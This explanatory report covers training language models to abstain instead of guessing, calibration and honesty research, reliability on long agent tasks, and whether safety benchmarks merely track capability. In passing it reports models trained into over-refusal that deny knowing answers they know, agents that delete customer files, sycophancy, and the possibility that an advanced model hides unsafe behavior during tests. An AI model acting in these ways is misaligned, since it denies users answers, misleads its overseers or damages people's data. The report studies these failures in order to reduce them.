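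*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of smaller, openly available models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found that they did worse. At a threshold of 0.75, instructing the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain and ignoring the threshold.

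Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't explain that result.

The wording of the prompt matters for larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was given a prompt that had worked for GPT-4o, and it abstained less than 5% of the time until the confidence threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases of that prompt, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. A developer could therefore raise a model's abstention rate by changing the prompt, without making the model any better at telling which of its answers are wrong. Training that rewards abstention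 may do better.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that follows one in a test may still guess in ordinary conversation. Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess" and counts a trivial error the same as a dangerous one.

### Have the tests changed?

Test makers have been slow to adopt the proposal. The Nature version cites one move toward it, a "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. But the paper still describes accuracy as the dominant measure. It cites Google's 2025 announcement of Gemini 3, which used accuracy as its headline result on SimpleQA, contrary to the intent of the test's creators. The paper's review of the ten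 tests dates from mid-2025, so it can't show whether any of them has changed since. In November 2026, Moon still treated the stated threshold as a proposal to test.

A company that trains its model to abstain will fall behind on every ranking that still counts only right answers, even if its customers would be better off, so each developer has a reason to wait for the others to do it first.

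## Which ways of reducing false answers also make a model more capable?

Developers can make false answers rarer by giving a model more knowledge, or by training it to hold back when it is unsure. In 2022, the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and argued that accuracy is a capability goal while calibration and honesty are safety goals. In their view, a model that sought the truth as well as possible would be a general research assistant, and people would probably use it to build more capable AI.

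Their division sorts the main methods roughly like this:

| Method | What it mainly changes | Kind of goal |
|---|---|---|
| More knowledge and better reasoning | Accuracy | Capability |
| Search and retrieval | Accuracy | Capability |
| Rewards for abstaining | How readily the model declines to answer | Closest to calibration |
| Calibration training | Calibration | Safety |
| Training or probing for honesty | Honesty | Safety |

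Abstaining fits the division least well because it is a behavior, but doing it at the right times depends on how well the model can judge its own answers.

### Knowledge, reasoning and search

A model that learns more facts or reasons better makes fewer false statements because it is more capable. Search has a similar effect. Hendrycks and Woodside list internet access as a general capability, so by their definition a model that can look things up is more capable.

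An early example is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI gave a text-only web browser in 2021. OpenAI trained it to search, follow links and quote pages in support of its answers, partly with human comparisons of its answers. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. The quotations also helped people check the answers, which is useful for safety even if the model is no more accurate. But a model that can use the web to answer questions can also use it for many other tasks.

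A simpler approach is retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. This still leaves many false answers. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model five Wikipedia passages with each question and told it to answer only when confident. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of queries people had typed into Google. Their results work out to about 27 right answers, 37 wrong answers and 36 abstentions per 100 questions. The model was often highly confident in its wrong answers, as measured by the probabilities it assigned to its own words.

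Search agents, which decide what to look up over several steps, can also make up an answer when they find nothing useful. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, attribute this to training that rewards only right answers. An agent needs some knowledge to know what to search for.

### What happens when only right answers earn a reward

*TruthRL* (2025) compares two ways to reward a model during reinforcement learning. Both give one point for a right answer. The first gives zero for anything else, while the second gives zero for "I don't know" and takes away a point for a wrong answer.

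The training method, group relative policy optimization, has the model answer the same question several times. It makes answers more likely if they earned more than the group's average and less likely if they earned less. Suppose that out of four attempts, one is right, two are wrong and one is "I don't know". Leaving out a step that rescales the results, the comparison looks like this:

| Answer | Right-or-wrong reward | Compared with average | Three-way reward | Compared with average |
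|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

The right-or-wrong reward discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a false answer. In the experiments, models trained with it quickly almost stopped abstaining, while those trained with the three-way reward still abstained sometimes.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, repeated the comparison with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and added a method of their own. They trained the models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions and tested them on others. These are the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers:

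| Training | Llama 3.1: right / abstained / wrong | Qwen2.5: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt to abstain if unsure | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0 / 63.0 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

The right-or-wrong reward raised both models' accuracy by at least 14 points, but Llama then gave fewer false answers and Qwen gave more. Llama had rarely abstained before training, so most of its new right answers replaced wrong ones. Qwen had abstained on about a third of the questions. After training it answered all of them, and its false answers rose from 44.5% to 63%. The same capability gain can therefore come with fewer or more false answers, depending on how often the model abstained before training.

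Since the test questions were not in the training set, the models probably improved mainly by recalling facts they already had and by guessing more. Qwen's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, also rose from 67.5% to 71.5%. Part of this gain came from guessing too, because Qwen had previously abstained on about 6% of them. Llama's score fell by about one point.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) describes a similar problem in mathematics. The researchers wrote problems that lacked the information needed to solve them, so the only good response was "I don't know". After ordinary reinforcement learning on solvable problems, some models refused the unsolvable ones over 80% less often.

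The remedy was to make unsolvable problems about 10% of the training data. A model earned a point only for answering "I don't know" to an unsolvable problem or giving the right answer to a solvable one. This restored much of the models' lost tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of solvable problems, three of the four models were as accurate as they were when trained without the added problems, and the fourth fell from 43% to 40%.

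The same remedy worked poorly for search agents. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues made 30% of the training questions unanswerable, an agent trained from scratch refused 52% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. An agent first trained on 5,000 examples of good searches hardly changed and refused less than 2% of test questions.

### When a model learns to refuse too much

Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. The three-way reward cut Qwen's false answers to 5%, but it cut its right answers by almost half. In some runs, Llama ended up abstaining on every question. Once that happens, every attempt gets the same reward, so none is better than average and the model stops learning.

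Early in training, when a model says "I don't know" to a question, its other attempts at that question are often all wrong. Abstaining then scores above the group's average, so the model learns to abstain more before it has learned to find the right answers. Gao and colleagues call this an "abstention trap". The caution can spread to other tasks. After three-way training on factual questions, Llama's score on BIG-Bench Hard dropped from 64.3% to 53.4%, and the model abstained on 28% of the problems.

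The size of the reward for saying "I don't know" matters a great deal. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one point, and "I don't know" earned an amount r that varied between runs. As with the confidence thresholds described earlier, answering earns more on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is greater than (1 + r)/2.

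| Reward for "I don't know" (r) | Chance of being right needed to answer | 2-billion-parameter model: right / wrong / abstained | 4-billion-parameter model: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Each question had four options, so a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, and with r at −0.5 the models had no reason to abstain. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences are unreliable, but the smaller model's move from never abstaining to always abstaining is far too large to be chance.

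The smaller model got about 47% of the questions right before training, so with r at zero it lost points on average by answering everything. The larger one got about 67% right and gained points by answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that when answering everything loses points on average, training can lower a model's general tendency to answer, even on questions it would get right.

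They then tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 500 questions that it usually answered correctly. Within ten training steps, its typical probability of answering fell from about 100% to less than 1%. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. Once the model almost never answers, the reward has almost no effect on whether it does. The same is true of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which should prevent such a change. The model's average reward rises toward zero because it has stopped losing points, so a developer who watches only that number would think training was going well.

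A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers ran that test once, and they chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points.

Search agents are especially prone to refusing too often, since refusing takes one step while finding an answer takes many. An agent that Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained from scratch refused 99.9% of the time, even though it earned only 0.05 points for refusing, compared with one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one.

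The more successful methods vary the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer. KARL's training program checks whether any of the model's attempts at a question was right. If so, it penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer. If every answer was wrong, it rewards abstaining. To avoid the abstention trap, KARL's first stage uses this reward for half of the questions and the right-or-wrong reward for the rest. When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model stopped saying "I don't know" and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

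Zhang, Fan and colleagues estimated how often an agent could answer each question and adjusted the reward to match. In the agent first trained on examples, false answers fell from about 44% to 28%, while right answers fell from 55% to 53%. Under Hendrycks and Woodside's division between safety and capability, almost all of this improvement was in safety, since the agent became no more accurate. Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may refuse more often on topics it knows less about, such as minority cultures, and leave some users with fewer answers.

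### Training for calibration and honesty

Developers can also have a model answer every question and state how confident it is, then decide separately which answers to show. A common way to score the stated confidence is the Brier score, which in one version is:

score = 1 − (Y − c)²

Here c is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is highest when c equals the model's actual chance of being right.

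By itself, this score can reward a model for becoming less accurate. If the model has a 40% chance of being right and reports 40%, it scores 0.76 on average. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports 0%, it scores a perfect 1. Che and colleagues prove that this incentive exists whenever a calibrated model is right less than half the time. They fix it by adding a bonus for right answers. If the bonus is two points, the answer with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.8 + 0.76 = 1.56 on average, while the wrong answer still scores 1.

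Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with this combined reward raised its accuracy from 43% to 69% and improved its calibration. The share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. The calibration score was a safety measure, but it had to be combined with a capability reward, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

CalibraRL also combines a reward for right answers with a penalty for misplaced confidence, and it varies the reward for abstaining. It reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by 30.8% on average across two models and three sets of questions. On Natural Questions, the gain was almost entirely in safety, since Llama 3's wrong answers fell from about 37 to 12 per 100 while its right answers fell by about one. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the training improved both safety and accuracy. Wrong answers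 fell from about 24 to 15 per 100, and right answers rose from 51 to 61.

Honesty is a different problem, because a model can be honestly mistaken. Training a model to report what it represents as true won't correct errors in those representations, but it can help when the model has the right answer and says something else, such as when it abandons a correct answer because a user objects. A model that refuses too much can also be dishonest. The model that stopped answering 500 questions was in effect claiming not to know things it knew.

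Researchers can study honesty by looking inside a model for what it represents as true. Hendrycks cited a 2022 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, as honesty research that did not improve general capabilities. Their method searches a model's internal activity for a pattern in which a statement and its negation have opposite values, without using labels for which statements are true. Its answers were about four percentage points more accurate on average than those the models gave when asked directly. The method gave better access to knowledge the models already had, not a new ability, but even this fairly pure example of honesty research made correct answers slightly easier to get.

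### How often leading models guess

Measuring false answers is harder than it sounds, because a more accurate model has fewer chances to abstain. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 of 40, or 50% |
| Model B | 80 | 12 | 8 | 12 of 20, or 60% |

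Model B makes fewer false statements overall, but it is more likely to guess when it can't answer correctly. It therefore makes more errors than the other model on questions that are too hard for both.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, calls the figure in the last column the "hallucination rate" in its test *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Model A would score 40 and model B 68.

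In late 2026, Artificial Analysis listed its lowest hallucination rate, 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium thinking effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. A model with that rate gives at most 4 false answers per 100 questions, no matter how few it gets right.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which leads in both accuracy and net score, closely resembles model B. It gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. It makes few false statements mainly because it knows so much. When it doesn't know an answer, it still guesses more than half the time.

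Google had earlier reduced guessing without making a model more knowledgeable. The hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis found that accuracy was 56% for the older model and 55% for the newer one. That works out to about 16 fewer false answers per 100 questions. The two versions may have differed in many ways, so this doesn't show which training method caused the drop.

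### Is knowing what you don't know an ability?

A model could get a hallucination rate of zero by answering "I don't know" to every question, which requires no ability. In September 2026, the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about one billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis. A low rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize its own errors.

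Good calibration isn't enough for a model to abstain well either. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 40 errors. To abstain well, it has to withhold wrong answers while keeping right ones, which requires some ability to tell them apart.

Models seem to differ in how well they choose which questions to leave unanswered. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, raising the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0.3 made the 4-billion-parameter model give up about 13 right answers to avoid 29 wrong ones per 100 questions. Raising it from −0.5 to zero made the 2-billion-parameter model give up 34 right answers to avoid 45 wrong ones. The larger model chose better, although some of the difference could come from how the training went.

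Detecting its own errors can also make a model more accurate. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and always detects its errors. If it gets a second, independent attempt at each question it missed, its accuracy rises to 84%, because it correctly answers 60% of the remaining 40%. Real models often repeat the same mistake and can't detect every error, so the gain would be smaller. But an AI agent that detects its own uncertainty can also search, check its work or ask someone for help. These steps matter more on long tasks, where one early error can make all the later work wrong.

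Some measures of capability already give credit for avoiding wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score, with a weight of 10% for AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% for avoiding wrong guesses, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A developer could therefore raise a model's score just by training it to guess less.

There is also evidence that abstaining well is fairly separate from general ability. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters on only 656 questions, adjusting the reward for abstaining according to how often the model's other attempts were right. They tested the models on AbstentionBench, whose creators had found no direct relationship between how well models abstain and how accurate they are. On questions that nobody knows the answer to, their model abstained more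 appropriately than three much larger commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The larger models were usually more accurate on questions that do have answers.

Recognizing a question that nobody can answer is in some ways easier than recognizing a gap in one's own knowledge, and the language model that graded the answers agreed with human graders only about 82% of the time. Even so, the result suggests that a developer can improve abstention substantially without first building a more capable model. Knowing what one doesn't know is probably an ability, but a narrow one. Hendrycks and Woodside's division works better if it is based on whether a method improves general capabilities rather than any ability at all.

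### Does honesty research have commercial effects?

Soon after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano disputed the claim that honesty research has no capability externalities. He said that confident false statements were "a major roadblock to lots of applications", including almost anything Google might release. Reducing them would make AI products more valuable and could attract more investment, even if the models learned nothing new.

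Hendrycks replied that he was concerned with general capabilities, not commercial value. He also distinguished honesty from truthfulness, and agreed that truthfulness had large capability externalities because it includes accuracy. He and Woodside had already accepted that companies are more likely to deploy systems that seem safe, and that safety work could therefore bring forward dangerous AI. But they thought safety work did this far less than direct work on capabilities. They also thought that avoiding every such effect would rule out too much, since even talking about the dangers of AI can attract investors to it.

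Christiano thought the AI safety community worried too much about capability externalities, and he wasn't arguing that researchers should avoid honesty work. He complained that people often used "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term. So he and Hendrycks agreed that ability and commercial value are different. They disagreed about whether an indirect effect through the market was large enough to matter, and neither estimated it for honesty research.

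The effect depends on how much an error costs. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 to a business and an abstention is worth nothing. Training to abstain might turn model A from the earlier example into a model that gets 58 questions right and 4 wrong and abstains on 38. The table shows what each model's answers to 100 questions would be worth:

| | Right / wrong / abstained | If an error costs $1 | If an error costs $10 |
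|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 / 20 / 20 | $40 | −$140 |
| Model B | 80 / 12 / 8 | $68 | −$40 |
| Model A after training to abstain | 58 / 4 / 38 | $54 | $18 |

When errors do little harm, the business should choose model B, which is more accurate. When errors do serious harm, only the model that abstains more is worth using, even though it has no more knowledge than model A. This supports Christiano's point, because training that adds no knowledge can make a model usable in fields such as medicine or law where a 20-point gain in accuracy does not.

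For general use, though, the obstacle turned out to be smaller than his remark suggests. More than a billion people were using ChatGPT by 2026, and even Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. Companies found plenty of customers while their models were still making things up, so solving the problem would probably add demand mainly in work where mistakes are expensive or hard to catch.

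## Does making failures rarer make a system more capable?

Under the proposal to sort research by worst-case and average-case performance, making rare failures rarer counts as safety work. But it can also be the most direct way to make an AI agent more capable at long tasks.

### When one error ruins the task

Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is then pⁿ. A system that is right 99% of the time can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. At 99.9%, it can complete a task of about 693 steps half the time, so making errors ten times rarer lets it do tasks about ten times longer.

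Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If H is the number of steps a system can complete with success rate s, then:

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point, so progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a system can handle grows quickly. The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the system never corrects its own mistakes.

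Sinha and colleagues tested how well this describes real models. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. When it answered without reasoning first, Qwen3-32B, the best openly available model tested, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns.

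Part of the decline came from the model's own errors. The more earlier answers in the conversation the researchers replaced with wrong ones, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Larger models did better in long conversations but still made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the conversation. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

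The researchers also measured how many numbers leading models could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows how much rare errors can matter. Both would score above 99.9% on a test of single steps, yet GPT-5 could add up about five times as many numbers.

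### What measurements of task length show

Real work rarely divides into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take human experts. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the simple model to METR's data by assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work. Under this assumption, each agent has a half-life. If it has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

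Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The first prediction was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was 15 minutes and whose 50% horizon was 59. Across models, however, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. The two horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 and 207 days, as would happen if the failure rate per minute kept halving.

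In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, with a parameter that is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if the rate falls as the task proceeds. The parameter was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

But the same curve can appear even if the failure rate never falls during any task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent will complete about 71% of one-hour tasks. If a single constant failure rate explained that result, the agent would complete about 6% of eight-hour tasks, but it will complete 25%, nearly all of them easy. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that curves of this kind can't rule out a failure rate that rises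 during a task, however precisely researchers measure the curves.

METR's newest measurements, updated in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), continue the trend. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Under the simple model, their failure rate per minute of human work would be halving at the same pace.

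The trend in time horizons is better established than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

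The time a task takes a human is also an uneven proxy for its number of steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking about 2 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 without the model becoming anywhere near ten times more reliable.

Results from METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's data with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated task length at 80% success was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

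Much less is known about high reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Ord's constant rate gives a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, while Hamilton's curve, with the parameter at 0.6, gives about two minutes. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but in one comparison its 99% horizon was 20 times as long. A model could therefore complete half of all week-long tasks and still fail one in a hundred tasks that take a person a few minutes.

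### Errors that repeat and errors that agents fix

The simple model also assumes that failures are random, but agents fail some tasks on every attempt. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated runs at a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

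GPT-5 already had the ability to do the tasks it sometimes completed and needed to use it more reliably, but it probably needed a new ability to do the tasks it always failed. Suppose an agent gets one decision in a 100-step task right only 10% of the time and each of the other 99 steps right 99.9% of the time. It will complete the task about 9% of the time. Making errors on the other steps ten times rarer would raise that only to about 10%.

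Judgment may be such a step. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A longer task can also make each step harder. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps. Later experiments suggested that most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model also did worse on the same steps when they were part of a longer task.

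These effects reduce the benefit of better single-step accuracy, but error correction can increase it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and fixed none. By the formula, it can complete 693 steps half the time instead of 69. Kwa and colleagues compared failed attempts by an older and a newer agent and found the newer one much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

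Checks from outside the model can also reduce errors. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, the same model's error rate returned to about the level of a short task. But in real work, someone has to verify the intermediate result.

### When a failure is rare and catastrophic

In a long chain of steps, one error can waste all the other work. When people use a system for separate requests, a bad answer to one of them usually leaves the others unaffected. The same reduction in errors then has a very different effect:

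| Chance of failure | Steps in a chain completed half the time | Average score on separate uses | Failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 99% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 6,900 | 99.99% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 693,000 | 99.9999% | 10 |

Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a lethal dose once in every 10,000 uses, and researchers reduce this to once in a million. Its average score rises by only about 0.01 percentage points, but at 10 million uses a day, it gives lethal advice 10 times a day instead of 1,000. Users who never encounter the failure would find the chatbot no more capable. The improvement could still determine whether a hospital or regulator allows the chatbot to be used, although even 10 lethal answers a day may be too many.

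An ordinary test would probably miss the difference. On a benchmark of 1,000 typical requests, the more dangerous version has about a 90% chance of giving no lethal answers. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, researchers would need about three million randomly chosen uses without a failure. Those uses would also have to resemble what people ask in the future.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety research needs different evidence from capability research because a good average can conceal rare, severe failures. A safety claim has to bound how likely and how bad the worst outcomes are. On this view, a 99.9% score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Navaie compares this with commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but does not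 propose that number for AI. Aircraft failures are better understood and have a long record, while people can give an AI system an unlimited variety of inputs, which no finite set of tests can cover. An advanced model might also hide unsafe behavior during the tests.

Averages can obscure catastrophic failures partly because most scores count every failure equally. If a lethal answer counted as a $1 million loss and an ordinary mistake as a $1 loss, the chatbot's improvement would be worth about $99 per use, while eliminating ordinary mistakes that occur in 5% of uses would be worth five cents per use. But researchers would still need to know how often lethal answers occur, and they can't determine that from a sample that contains none.

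### Where RLHF and hallucination training fall

RLHF and hallucination training have mostly reduced failures that are far more common than these. Before such training, in the tests described earlier, GPT-3 made up content and search agents gave false answers more than 40% of the time. Ordinary users would notice failures this frequent within a few questions, which helps explain why reducing them made products more useful.

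RLHF optimizes average reward, so it provides little signal to change a model's behavior in cases that rarely appear in training. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano offers a way to identify work that goes further. The projects he favors include those concerned with failure rates that are "small relative to fine-tuning dataset size".

A failure is roughly this rare if the training data would be expected to contain less than one example of it. For instance, a one-in-a-million failure would be this rare in a dataset the size of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts. Collecting a few more ordinary comparisons would not help much, so researchers would have to search for the failure deliberately, create artificial examples, or find a method that works on cases the model has never seen.

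By this standard, the original InstructGPT work and most training against false answers deal with common failures. The same techniques can also help with rare ones. For example, researchers could search for prompts that provoke dangerous answers and then use RLHF to train against them. Christiano supports this kind of adversarial training as an improvement to RLHF.

The boundary depends on how much data a developer has. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses happens about 1,000 times a day in a chatbot with 10 million daily uses. If the developer can recognize these failures, it can soon train against them like any other common mistake. But if the failure is a lethal answer, the developer can't responsibly wait to collect 1,000 examples. Christiano's criterion therefore also covers cases where researchers can't train on examples from real use. He suggests studying the problem safely by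 choosing harmless failures and deliberately limiting the training data.

### How well the worst-case line works

Distinguishing worst-case failures from frequent ones helps identify work that companies might neglect. Customers complain about frequent mistakes, and standard tests measure them, so developers have strong reasons to fix them even without safety funding. A failure that appears once in a million uses may go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

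Researchers who say they work on alignment don't always report worst-case results. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers, including four on RLHF, and found worst-case or adversarial results in only four of the ten. One person classified the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

The worst-case line works poorly for agents, because a rare error in a single step can cause frequent failures in a long task. A company selling a coding agent has a strong commercial reason to reduce such errors from one in 1,000 steps to one in 10,000. By the formula, a 5,000-step task would then succeed about 61% of the time instead of less than 1%. Under the worst-case line, this work might count as safety research, though it would make the agent much more capable.

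An agent might instead complete the task but delete a customer's files along the way. A test that checks only the finished work would count this as a success, so preventing the deletion would not raise the agent's score. A rare failure therefore matters for capability only if it stops the system from doing its task. Often a failure both causes harm and stops the task, as when an agent deletes files that it needs later.

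Work on worst-case failures can also make products more valuable. Christiano expected adversarial training to keep making AI systems more useful in practice, so he expected it to face the same objections as RLHF.

Common failures can be dangerous too. Christiano's list of promising research includes training models to answer correctly when people can't easily judge the answers, and fixing cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. Either problem could occur every day without users noticing. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o affected ordinary conversations. Under a strict worst-case rule, fixing it would count as capability research, even though the fix made the model safer and, for some users, less appealing.

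## Can benchmarks separate safety progress from general ability?

Sorting failures by how rare they are leaves many cases open to argument. In 2024, Ren and colleagues proposed measuring the difference between safety and capability instead. If generally more capable models also score higher on a safety benchmark, a developer can raise the score just by building a more capable model. A higher score is then weak evidence of progress on safety in particular.

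### From test scores to a correlation

The researchers tested 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, all openly available. They gave each model 12 capability tests on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, then rescaled the results so that every test had an average of 0 and the same spread.

They then combined the 12 results into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most across models. This sum is called the first principal component. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the score captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78% in the base models'.

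Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The result is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated.

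This table applies the method to five invented models and two capability tests. A higher safety score means a safer model.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting flattery | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
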